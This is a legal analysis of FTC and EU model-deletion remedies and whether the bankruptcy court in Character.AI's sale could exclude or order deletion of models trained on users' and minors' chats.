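| Avast (2024) | Browsing histories | Sold them after saying its products would block tracking | Models, algorithms and software based on the data | Yes |

Cambridge Analytica, which had filed for bankruptcy in 2018, never answered the FTC's complaint, and the commission issued an opinion and order against it. Wilf-Townsend describes this as a consent order, and the law firm Mintz (2024) calls it a settlement, but only the company's former chief executive and the developer of the app that collected the data settled, each separately from the company's case. The case against the company was the only one of these cases that did not settle, and nobody argued the company's side.

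Rite Aid was also bankrupt when it settled, and its agreement needed the bankruptcy court's approval. Bankruptcy therefore doesn't rule out a model deletion order, at least when the company agrees to it.

The Rite Aid case widened the remedy because the FTC objected mainly to how the company had used face recognition, not how it had obtained the data. Mintz notes that it was the first time the FTC had used its power over unfair practices against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI. Rite Aid also had to ask outside companies that had received the images to delete them and anything derived from them. The Ring order narrowed the remedy by making an exception where deletion was technically infeasible. A company with poor records would have an obvious reason to rely on that exception.

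Even in these years, the FTC did not always seek the deletion of models. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's Alexa recordings and using them to improve its voice recognition. The resulting order barred Amazon from using the recordings it had to delete to build or improve models, but did not require it to destroy models it had already trained.

### The position since 2025

The latest FTC orders known to require model deletion became final on 13 January 2025. They were against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, two companies that sold phone location data. President Trump took office a week later, and in March he dismissed Slaughter, the remedy's main advocate on the commission.

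On 23 January 2025, Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the order as a significant shift in federal policy. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of past FTC orders that might unduly burden AI innovation.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC reopened and set aside its order against the AI writing company Rytr (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). The FTC had originally objected that Rytr's tool could write fake customer reviews. It now concluded that the case burdened innovation and, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, that the complaint had not properly alleged a violation. The order had stopped Rytr from offering a review-writing service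 but had not required it to destroy a model, so the decision is only indirect evidence about deletion. It does show that the current commission will undo a final AI order to protect innovation.

A more direct sign came on 30 March 2026, when Commissioner Mark Meador said at a conference that deleting data and algorithms is among "the more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that the FTC settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match the same day. It had accused them of deceptive data practices, but the settlement required neither payment nor deletion. A $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney did not require deletion either.

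Two settlements are not many, and the Disney case was about mislabelled YouTube videos rather than a model trained on children's data. Meador also said that "all options are definitely on the table". The FTC has not given up the remedy, but it seems much less likely to ask for it than it was in 2023.

No US agency or court appears to have ordered the destruction of a large generative model. CyberScoop reported in 2023 that the FTC could make a company delete a large language model trained on improperly obtained data, but the known orders mostly involved specialised tools such as face recognition. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. In the largest settlement so far over training data, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of their books, but it did not have to destroy its models.

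### Whether a court would order it

No federal law mentions model deletion, so the FTC relies on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. It can do this mainly by holding its own administrative proceedings and ordering a company to stop, or by asking a federal court for an injunction under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. Slaughter argued that deletion falls within the commission's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

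This argument is plausible, but as of 2025 Wilf-Townsend had found no court decision on it. The settlements don't establish what a judge could impose, because a company may accept a harsh order to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Everalbum also gave up its right to challenge its order in court. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that a consent decree can provide more than a court could have ordered after a trial.

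In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that section 13(b) does not let the FTC recover money for consumers. The FTC had won $1.27 billion from a payday lending business under that section. A company could argue that the section does not let the FTC make it disgorge algorithms either.

Hutson and Winters, two of the remedy's strongest supporters, once accepted that the FTC could not seek model deletion under section 13(b) after *AMG*. They wrote this in *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (2022), an early draft of their article on deletion, where they also noted that deletion is "not monetary". Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling doesn't affect deletion, because deletion involves no payment and stops the future use of a model. He cites the published 2024 version of their article in support.

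Wilf-Townsend's reading is more convincing because the Court said that section 13(b) still allows forward-looking injunctions. But that reading fits awkwardly with the word "disgorgement", which suggests taking away past gains. A lawyer defending a deletion order would do better to argue that the company's continued use of the model is harmful.

An older case, *FTC v. Royal Milling* (1933), could cause the FTC more trouble. The Supreme Court said that the commission should not destroy a company's valuable trade names if something less drastic would work. A model can be worth far more than a trade name, so a company fighting deletion would probably cite this case and propose a filter or retraining instead.

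Cases about children's data have a firmer legal basis because the children's privacy law sets specific duties and allows fines. Hutson and Winters think the government got such a strong settlement from Kurbo because the violations were clear. Cases about adults' data usually depend on whether a practice was unfair or deceptive, which is easier to dispute.

States could also seek model deletion, as the FTC has. Texas asked for it when it sued Meta over face recognition, and other states could try similar arguments under their own consumer protection laws. Copyright law lets courts order the destruction of things used to make infringing copies, though judges can refuse. Outside copyright, judges deciding whether to grant a permanent injunction often weigh the harm to each side and the public interest.

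### What counts as a derived model

The phrase "in whole or in part" works well enough when a company has trained one model on one dataset, but it is harder to apply to modern chatbots.

Suppose a company fine-tunes model A on a set of chats that includes Dana's, then uses A to generate a million practice conversations and trains model B on them. A regulator could say that the company developed B partly with Dana's data, and the company could reply that it never trained B on her chats. The regulator's reading fits the wording better, since the company could not have produced the practice conversations in the same way without A. But if every model trained on another model's output counts as developed with the original data, one unlawfully obtained chat could make each new version subject to deletion for years.

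Other cases are less clear. Engineers might read Dana's chat, notice that the character gave bad advice about antidepressants and write new training examples from scratch. They used her data, but a model trained on those examples may contain nothing from it. The Ring order dealt with a related problem by covering models developed from the "review and annotation" of videos.

If the company started with an open-weight model, the original would not have to be deleted, because it is not derived from the chats. Wilf-Townsend points out that a court order normally binds only the parties to a case, so ordering Meta to delete one of its open-weight models would not affect copies that other people had already downloaded.

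Hutson and Winters recommend that enforcers name the models they know are affected. Naming them would also protect an order from being thrown out as too vague, as the FTC's data security order against the laboratory LabMD was in 2018. Hutson and Winters also want companies to record where their data came from and which models used it. Without such records, a company could honestly swear that it had deleted every affected model and be wrong.

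### The European opinion

European regulators have been more specific about when they might order deletion. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Jones cites the opinion as a reason for European authorities to examine any transfer of Character.AI's data or models that falls under EU law.

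According to the opinion, an authority that finds unlawful training can fine the company, temporarily restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing that part isn't possible, the authority can order the company to delete the whole dataset, the model or both. It must consider whether deletion is proportionate, and it can consider whether the company could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining.

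The European approach also depends on whether the model still contains personal data. Privacy law continues to apply to the model if people could recover personal data from it by any reasonably likely means. If the chance of recovering any is insignificant, the model counts as anonymous, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The FTC's orders make no such distinction, so Everalbum had to destroy its models whether or not anyone could recover a face from them.

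The opinion also covers a company that deploys a model someone else trained, which could include a buyer. That company should check appropriately whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The opinion guides national authorities and does not itself order companies to act. In 2025 Italy's privacy authority fined the maker of Replika, another companion chatbot, €5 million but did not order it to delete the model.

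### The case for deletion

Winters, who signed the Consumer Federation's letter, is one of the remedy's leading academic advocates. He was a lawyer at EPIC when he wrote the 2022 draft with the privacy lawyer Jevan Hutson. His remark to Judge Shannon about precedent was therefore informed, but he had already argued for using the remedy more aggressively.

Hutson and Winters mainly argue that the threat of losing its models gives a company a reason to check for consent before collecting data. If the worst it risks is a fine and the loss of some old data, collecting as much as possible and sorting out consent later can be profitable. A large company could treat a penalty like Kurbo's $1.5 million as a cost of doing business. Everalbum paid no fine, so deletion was the most serious part of its punishment.

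They also argue that deletion makes up for regulators' lack of information, because an agency can order it without calculating a company's profit. To set a fine that removes that profit, the agency would have to work out how much money the model made and how much of it came from the unlawful data, and the company knows far more about both.

The two authors accept that the remedy is blunt. They write in their draft that a company could contaminate a model just by not mentioning training in an outdated privacy policy. They think this bluntness is useful because it forces companies to be careful. It also explains why critics worry about large models.

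### Proportionality

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule. He estimates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the text reportedly used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. If using them had been unlawful, the usual wording of the FTC's orders would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model, although nearly all of its value came from elsewhere. The same would be true of one unlawfully used blog post. In traditional disgorgement, by contrast, a court takes only the profit that came from the wrong.

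He also worries that, in private lawsuits, someone with a minor claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement far larger than any harm they suffered.

This objection is strong against applying the usual wording to every model, but weaker against the orders the FTC has obtained. Wilf-Townsend himself thinks those orders were plausibly proportionate, because models like Everalbum's seem to have depended heavily on the disputed data.

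Destroying a companion chatbot's model could be proportionate or excessive, depending on how much of its data was unlawfully obtained. Dana's 130,000 tokens would be about 0.0013% of a fine-tuning set of 10 billion tokens, so destroying a model over her chats alone would be excessive. If the company had misled everyone whose chats were in the set, the unlawful share could be close to 100%. The fine-tuning data may also matter more than its size suggests, since it can turn a general model into one that people want to confide in. Wilf-Townsend says courts would need to take particular care when valuing the contribution of fine-tuning data.

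He proposes that a judge first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably fair. Otherwise the judge should consider whether the company knew it was breaking the law, how much harm the model would keep doing and whether a milder order would work. He compares this to the law on a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts often let an innocent builder pay for the strip of land instead of demolishing the building, but they are less forgiving if the builder knew where the boundary was.

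A judge should also consider what the company would lose. If it can retrain the model on lawful data, an order to delete the old one costs it roughly the price of retraining and causes some disruption. That price is low for a small fine-tuned model, but it could be hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading general-purpose one.

### Harm to users and other businesses

Destroying a model can hurt people who rely on it, even though they did nothing wrong. When Replika restricted erotic role-play in 2023, some users grieved as if they had lost a partner. Deleting a companion app's main model could affect many more people, including some whose privacy the deletion order was meant to protect.

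This is a good reason to give a company time to prepare a replacement, and the 90 days in the Everalbum and Kurbo orders might be enough for a small model. Users could keep their characters and chat histories, but the replacement might have a noticeably different personality. A regulator could reduce the shock by requiring advance notice, but some loss would be unavoidable.

Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, adds that AI products often combine data, models and software from several companies, so destroying one model can hurt businesses that had no part in the wrongdoing while the company responsible loses little. She uses Rite Aid as an example of a case where this remedy fits poorly. Rite Aid's face recognition system came from an outside supplier, so the models derived from its shoppers' images may not have been the ones that wrongly flagged people.

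The Rite Aid order is easier to defend as a whole, because it also banned the company for five years from using face recognition for security. The ban dealt with the false accusations, and the deletion stopped Rite Aid from benefiting from the images. Lee's point still holds for any order that relies on deletion alone to fix harm caused by how a company uses a model.

### Deterrence and alternatives

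Deletion orders have a mixed record as a deterrent. When the FTC ordered deletion, Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt, Everalbum had closed its app, and Edmodo had stopped operating in the United States. Google and Amazon kept the models at issue in the YouTube and Alexa cases. A large AI company might reasonably conclude from this history that regulators order deletion only when it would do the business little harm.

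A supporter could reply that this is a reason to use the remedy more consistently. Some deterrence would also be invisible, because a company that decides not to train on doubtful data never faces a case. But the threat has probably weakened since Meador's remarks, and nobody has measured how much it changed companies' behaviour.

A milder order could require retraining, an output filter or machine unlearning, although filters and unlearning are less reliable. Retraining usually comes closest to deletion because the company has to give up the old model, though it can still offer a similar service. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), co-written by an early advocate of deletion, examines what unlearning means for privacy law.

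Wilf-Townsend also suggests making a company pay a fee each time its model produces something too similar to protected work. That might suit a novelist, who sells writing for a living, but it would do little for Dana, who never wanted to sell her conversations about depression and would probably prefer that nobody could generate them.

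## Whether the bankruptcy court could withhold or delete Character.AI's models

Judge Shannon can probably keep Character.AI's models out of the sale, because he doesn't have to approve a deal that includes them. He is much less likely to order the company to delete them. Nobody appears to have asked him to, and no court has found that the company trained them unlawfully.

### What the states asked for

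Jones reports that the attorneys general, in their November objection, asked the judge to exclude specific categories of sensitive data from any sale, along with the models trained on that data. The Illinois Attorney General's summary of the objection mentions children's chats and other sensitive data but not models. Jones is probably right, because he also reports that the states cited FTC orders to destroy models, which would be odd to cite if they were worried only about chat logs.

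The states mainly asked the judge to reject the November terms. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) describes excluding sensitive data as the minimum they would accept.

Winters's letter to the judge mentioned deletion as a remedy but made no request, while the states formally requested a milder remedy. They may not have asked for deletion because a judge at a sale hearing decides what the company can sell, and an order to destroy something would usually require a separate lawsuit.

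Even the milder request could cover nearly every model that Character.AI trained on chats. About a tenth of its US accounts belong to registered minors. If a tenth of its stored conversations also came from minors, and it picked just 100 conversations at random for training, the chance that none came from minors would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Real training sets are far larger. Unless the company filtered out minors' chats, the only unaffected models may be the open-weight ones it had not yet trained further.

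Character.AI has made concessions on children's accounts but none publicly on its models. Its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, lists the AI models among the assets Smirks and Pangs is buying. Neither the buyer nor the creditors seem to have responded publicly to the states' request about the models.

### How this case differs from the FTC's

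In the FTC's cases, the government accused a company of breaking the law, and the company usually agreed to delete its models. Judge Shannon has to decide whether selling the platform on these terms is a sensible use of a bankrupt company's assets. The states say the chatbot service "appears to violate" their consumer protection laws, but they have not had to prove it.

To decide whether the training was unlawful, the judge would need to know which chats went into which models, what the company had told users and whether parents had consented. The judge would have little time to establish this in a two-day hearing on two separate sales. The states also complain that Character.AI gave bidders information about its safety failures and legal risks but has not given it to the court.

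Even in Rite Aid's bankruptcy, the closest precedent, the court did not have to impose deletion on an unwilling company.

### Refusing the sale or leaving the models out

Section 363(b) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the judge approve or refuse a sale. Courts in Delaware generally look for a sound business reason, a fair price, proper notice and a buyer acting in good faith. The judge can't rewrite the contract, but he can refuse to approve it unless the models are excluded. Smirks and Pangs would then have to decide whether it still wanted the platform. The power to refuse a sale is well established, but no judge appears to have refused one over how a company trained a model.

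The Bankruptcy Code's rule on customers' personal data is of little help to the states, because a file of model weights probably doesn't count as personally identifiable information, even if the model can reproduce a few people's details. The privacy ombudsman could still advise the judge to leave the models out of the sale.

The states could also question what the company owns. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, explains that section 541(a) gives a bankrupt company's estate only the rights the company already had. Any limits the company had accepted on its use of training data could therefore also restrict its sale of the resulting model. The paper notes that some data licences restrict the commercial use of anything developed from the data, but that courts have not directly addressed how such restrictions apply to AI training.

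Character.AI would probably reply that users gave it permission when they accepted its terms. That reply is weaker for children, who can often cancel their contracts. Still, a company usually owns what it builds, even with misused data, so the misuse of data may be a better reason to put conditions on a sale than to prevent one.

Other developers' rights probably wouldn't prevent a sale, even though some of the models began as open-weight models. Chafetz and colleagues say that a company generally can't transfer a non-exclusive copyright licence without the owner's consent. But developers of open-weight models usually offer the same licence to anyone, so the buyer could get its own.

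### Conditions and settlements

Judge Shannon seems more inclined to change the terms of a sale than to block it. Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, reported that the states were about to lose their challenge to the bidding rules, although a clause treating silence as consent had been removed. The judge later accepted Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder only if Character.AI named its backer, Harrison Dupré reported. He could attach conditions to the models in the same way.

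One useful condition would require an independent test of the models against the children's chats before the sale closes. Another would give the buyer 90 days, the period in the Everalbum and Kurbo orders, to replace every affected model with one trained without minors' chats. Until then, the buyer could run the old models but not sell or license them.

Since the buyer can refuse conditions it has not accepted, the parties could negotiate a settlement and ask the judge to approve it under Bankruptcy Rule 9019. The judge would weigh the states' chances of winning, the cost of a long dispute and the creditors' interests.

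A settlement is the most realistic way to get any of the models deleted. Nobody would have to establish a new legal power, and the buyer would have a reason to agree, since 42 attorneys general could otherwise investigate it as soon as it took over.

### A case that continues after the sale

Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company. Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public. They can continue to seek an injunction, but can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. An order to delete a model would be an injunction, so a state could probably seek such an order while the company is bankrupt.

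Kentucky already has a suit under way. It seeks an injunction, civil penalties and disgorgement, according to State AG Report, a publication that follows attorneys general. Disgorgement could mean only money, not the models.

Kentucky is unlikely to get a ruling by 31 December, when Character.AI expects to close the sale. Smirks and Pangs, which never deceived Character.AI's users, would then own the models. Its contract calls for a finding that it is not liable for users' past interactions with the service.

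A state could reply that running the models is the buyer's own conduct. In a 1993 case about Torwico Electronics, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that a state's order to clean up continuing pollution was not a claim that bankruptcy could wipe out. A model that can reproduce children's chats is somewhat similar, because the risk continues as long as someone uses it. The comparison is much weaker for a model that only learned a conversational style from those chats. No court appears to have applied the pollution cases to a model.

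The states could improve their position by asking for a clause in the sale order that preserves their power to enforce the law against the buyer. Such clauses are common. New chatbot safety laws will also give states ways to put pressure on the buyer. Bot Mutiny, citing California's attorney general, reports that these laws take effect in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut on 1 January 2027, the day after the planned closing. But they would mainly help the states police how the chatbots behave, not how the company trained them.

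If the judge approves the sale over the states' objection, the states will have to act quickly, because section 363(m) generally prevents an appeal from undoing a completed sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court paused the sale first.

### Whether the judge could order deletion himself

Section 105(a) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a judge issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the Code. The Supreme Court ruled in *Law v. Siegel* (2014) that judges can't use this power to override the Code's specific rules. None of those rules mentions destroying a model, and creditors would argue that destroying something valuable defeats the Code's purpose.

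Someone who wants an injunction in a bankruptcy also generally has to file a separate lawsuit within the case, called an adversary proceeding. Even if the states' objection had asked for deletion, the judge could have told them to file one. Deletion against the company's wishes is therefore untested, and very unlikely at the December hearing.

Deleting the models would be much easier with the company's consent. Character.AI could include deletion in its Chapter 11 plan, the document that sets out how it will pay creditors and wind up. Someone could also pay to have the models deleted, as a Disney subsidiary did with Toysmart's customer list.

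### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | Users | What remains | Service | Creditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove minors' logs only | Known minors' chats stay out of the buyer's hands, but adults' chats transfer | The company keeps the minors' logs, and the buyer's models keep what they learned from them | Continues much as before | Probably keep the full price |
| Remove all logs | Everyone loses their chat history unless they agree to move it | The company keeps the logs, and the buyer gets the models | Continues, but characters forget past conversations | Probably get much less |
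| Exclude affected models | Characters may change personality | The company keeps the models intact | Needs replacement models | Lose some value, but could sell the models later |
| Delete affected models | Characters may change personality | The logs and any outside copies of the models survive | Needs replacement models | Lose some value and any chance of a later sale |

The first row is close to what the company now offers. The last two rows assume that the minors' logs are also kept from the buyer, as the company has promised. Otherwise, deleting the models would achieve little, because the buyer could train new ones on the same chats. The buyer could still train new models on adults' chats, so protecting adults would also require a limit on training.

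Removing all the logs would protect adults' privacy best, but it would hurt users who want to keep using the app. The new owner could reduce that harm by letting users choose to bring their chats with them.

The effect on creditors depends mostly on whether the buyer completes the purchase. The company owes more than $50 million, so if Smirks and Pangs cut its bid by, say, $3 million because it had to replace the models, creditors would lose at most 6 cents for each dollar owed. If it withdrew and nobody took its place, they could lose nearly 50 cents. Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder, so a loss that large is unlikely, but it might also refuse to buy the platform without its models.

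### What happens to an excluded model

A model left out of the sale would still belong to Character Technologies. The company could sell it later, or ask to abandon it under section 554 as property not worth keeping. Abandonment takes property out of the bankruptcy and usually returns it to the company, but doesn't destroy it.

The company would have few people left to guard the models, which are easy to copy. Its three Kaiju models have 157 billion parameters in total. At two bytes per parameter, the models would take up about 314 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

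An order to exclude the models should therefore say who will hold them, ban anyone from using them and set a date for deciding what happens to them. Deleting them immediately may be a mistake, because Kentucky might need them to prove what the company trained on. An independent custodian could keep one copy until the case ended and then destroy it.

### Copies held by Google and Disney

Google may already have some of Character.AI's models. In August 2024, Character.AI announced that it was giving Google a non-exclusive licence to its existing language model technology. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that also brought Character.AI's founders back to Google. Character.AI did not say in the announcement whether Google would receive model weights or users' chats. Google later said it had not used Character.AI's models or technology in its products.

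The licence presumably doesn't cover models that Character.AI built afterwards, including most of those based on open weights. But teenagers were using the app well before August 2024, so an older model could have been trained on their chats.

Judge Shannon would struggle to get any copy that Google holds deleted, because Google isn't asking him to approve anything and an order against Character.AI would not normally bind it. Character.AI can't simply use bankruptcy to take the technology back either, because Section 365(n) allows a licensee of intellectual property to keep its rights even if a bankrupt licensor rejects the contract. A regulator that wanted Google to delete a model would probably have to bring a case against Google.

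Disney would be easier for the judge to restrict, because its licence needs the judge's approval. The licence is perpetual and covers "certain Company intellectual property", which could include model weights even though it excludes the chats. If it does, Disney could still use the models even if they were kept from Smirks and Pangs. The judge could ask Disney to state in the order whether it is getting any models trained on users' conversations, and refuse to include them.

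The states filed a separate objection to the Disney licence, according to Duncan. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* that the proposed order includes a release dating back to the beginning of time. A release by Character.AI would not normally stop a state from enforcing its own laws, but the states have good reason to get written confirmation of this.

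No court order could remove what Disney's 66 new employees learned while building the models. They could use that knowledge to build similar models, but models built without the chats would not contain users' secrets.

### Whether creditors should benefit from the models

Creditors have a reasonable case for selling the models with the platform. They did not choose the training data, and some of them may be families with claims over harm to their children. Buyers were also hard to find. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* that, before the auction, 28 potential buyers had made one offer, which was unusable. The company's banker blamed litigation and regulatory risk. If losses continued at August's rate, a month's delay to investigate the models would cost $8 million to $9 million, about a third of the cash price for the platform.

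Bankruptcy law also generally avoids punishing a company at its creditors' expense. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, for example, ordinary creditors are paid before most government fines. Destroying a valuable model could similarly harm creditors by leaving less money to repay them.

Jones argues that the judge should pause the sale of the data and the models, because the company may have built its core assets from data it had no right to use. One of his examples is Sewell Setzer's chats. The Setzer family's case has ended, but it is still unclear whether Character.AI trained its models on those chats.

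If a company could train a model on children's secrets, go bankrupt and sell the model, lenders would have less reason to ask where a start-up gets its data. Creditors also aren't entitled to be paid from every asset that could be sold. For example, a bankrupt shop can't sell counterfeit handbags to pay its suppliers, because federal law requires a bankrupt company to obey state law when managing its property. But selling counterfeits is itself illegal, and no US law clearly bans selling a model on the grounds that its developer obtained some of the training data unlawfully.

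The creditors have a strong argument against deleting models as a punishment, but a much weaker one against replacing models that might reveal children's chats, because replacement could cost them very little. Models based on open weights are cheap to replace, and few buyers would pay much for the older in-house models, which Character.AI was already abandoning.
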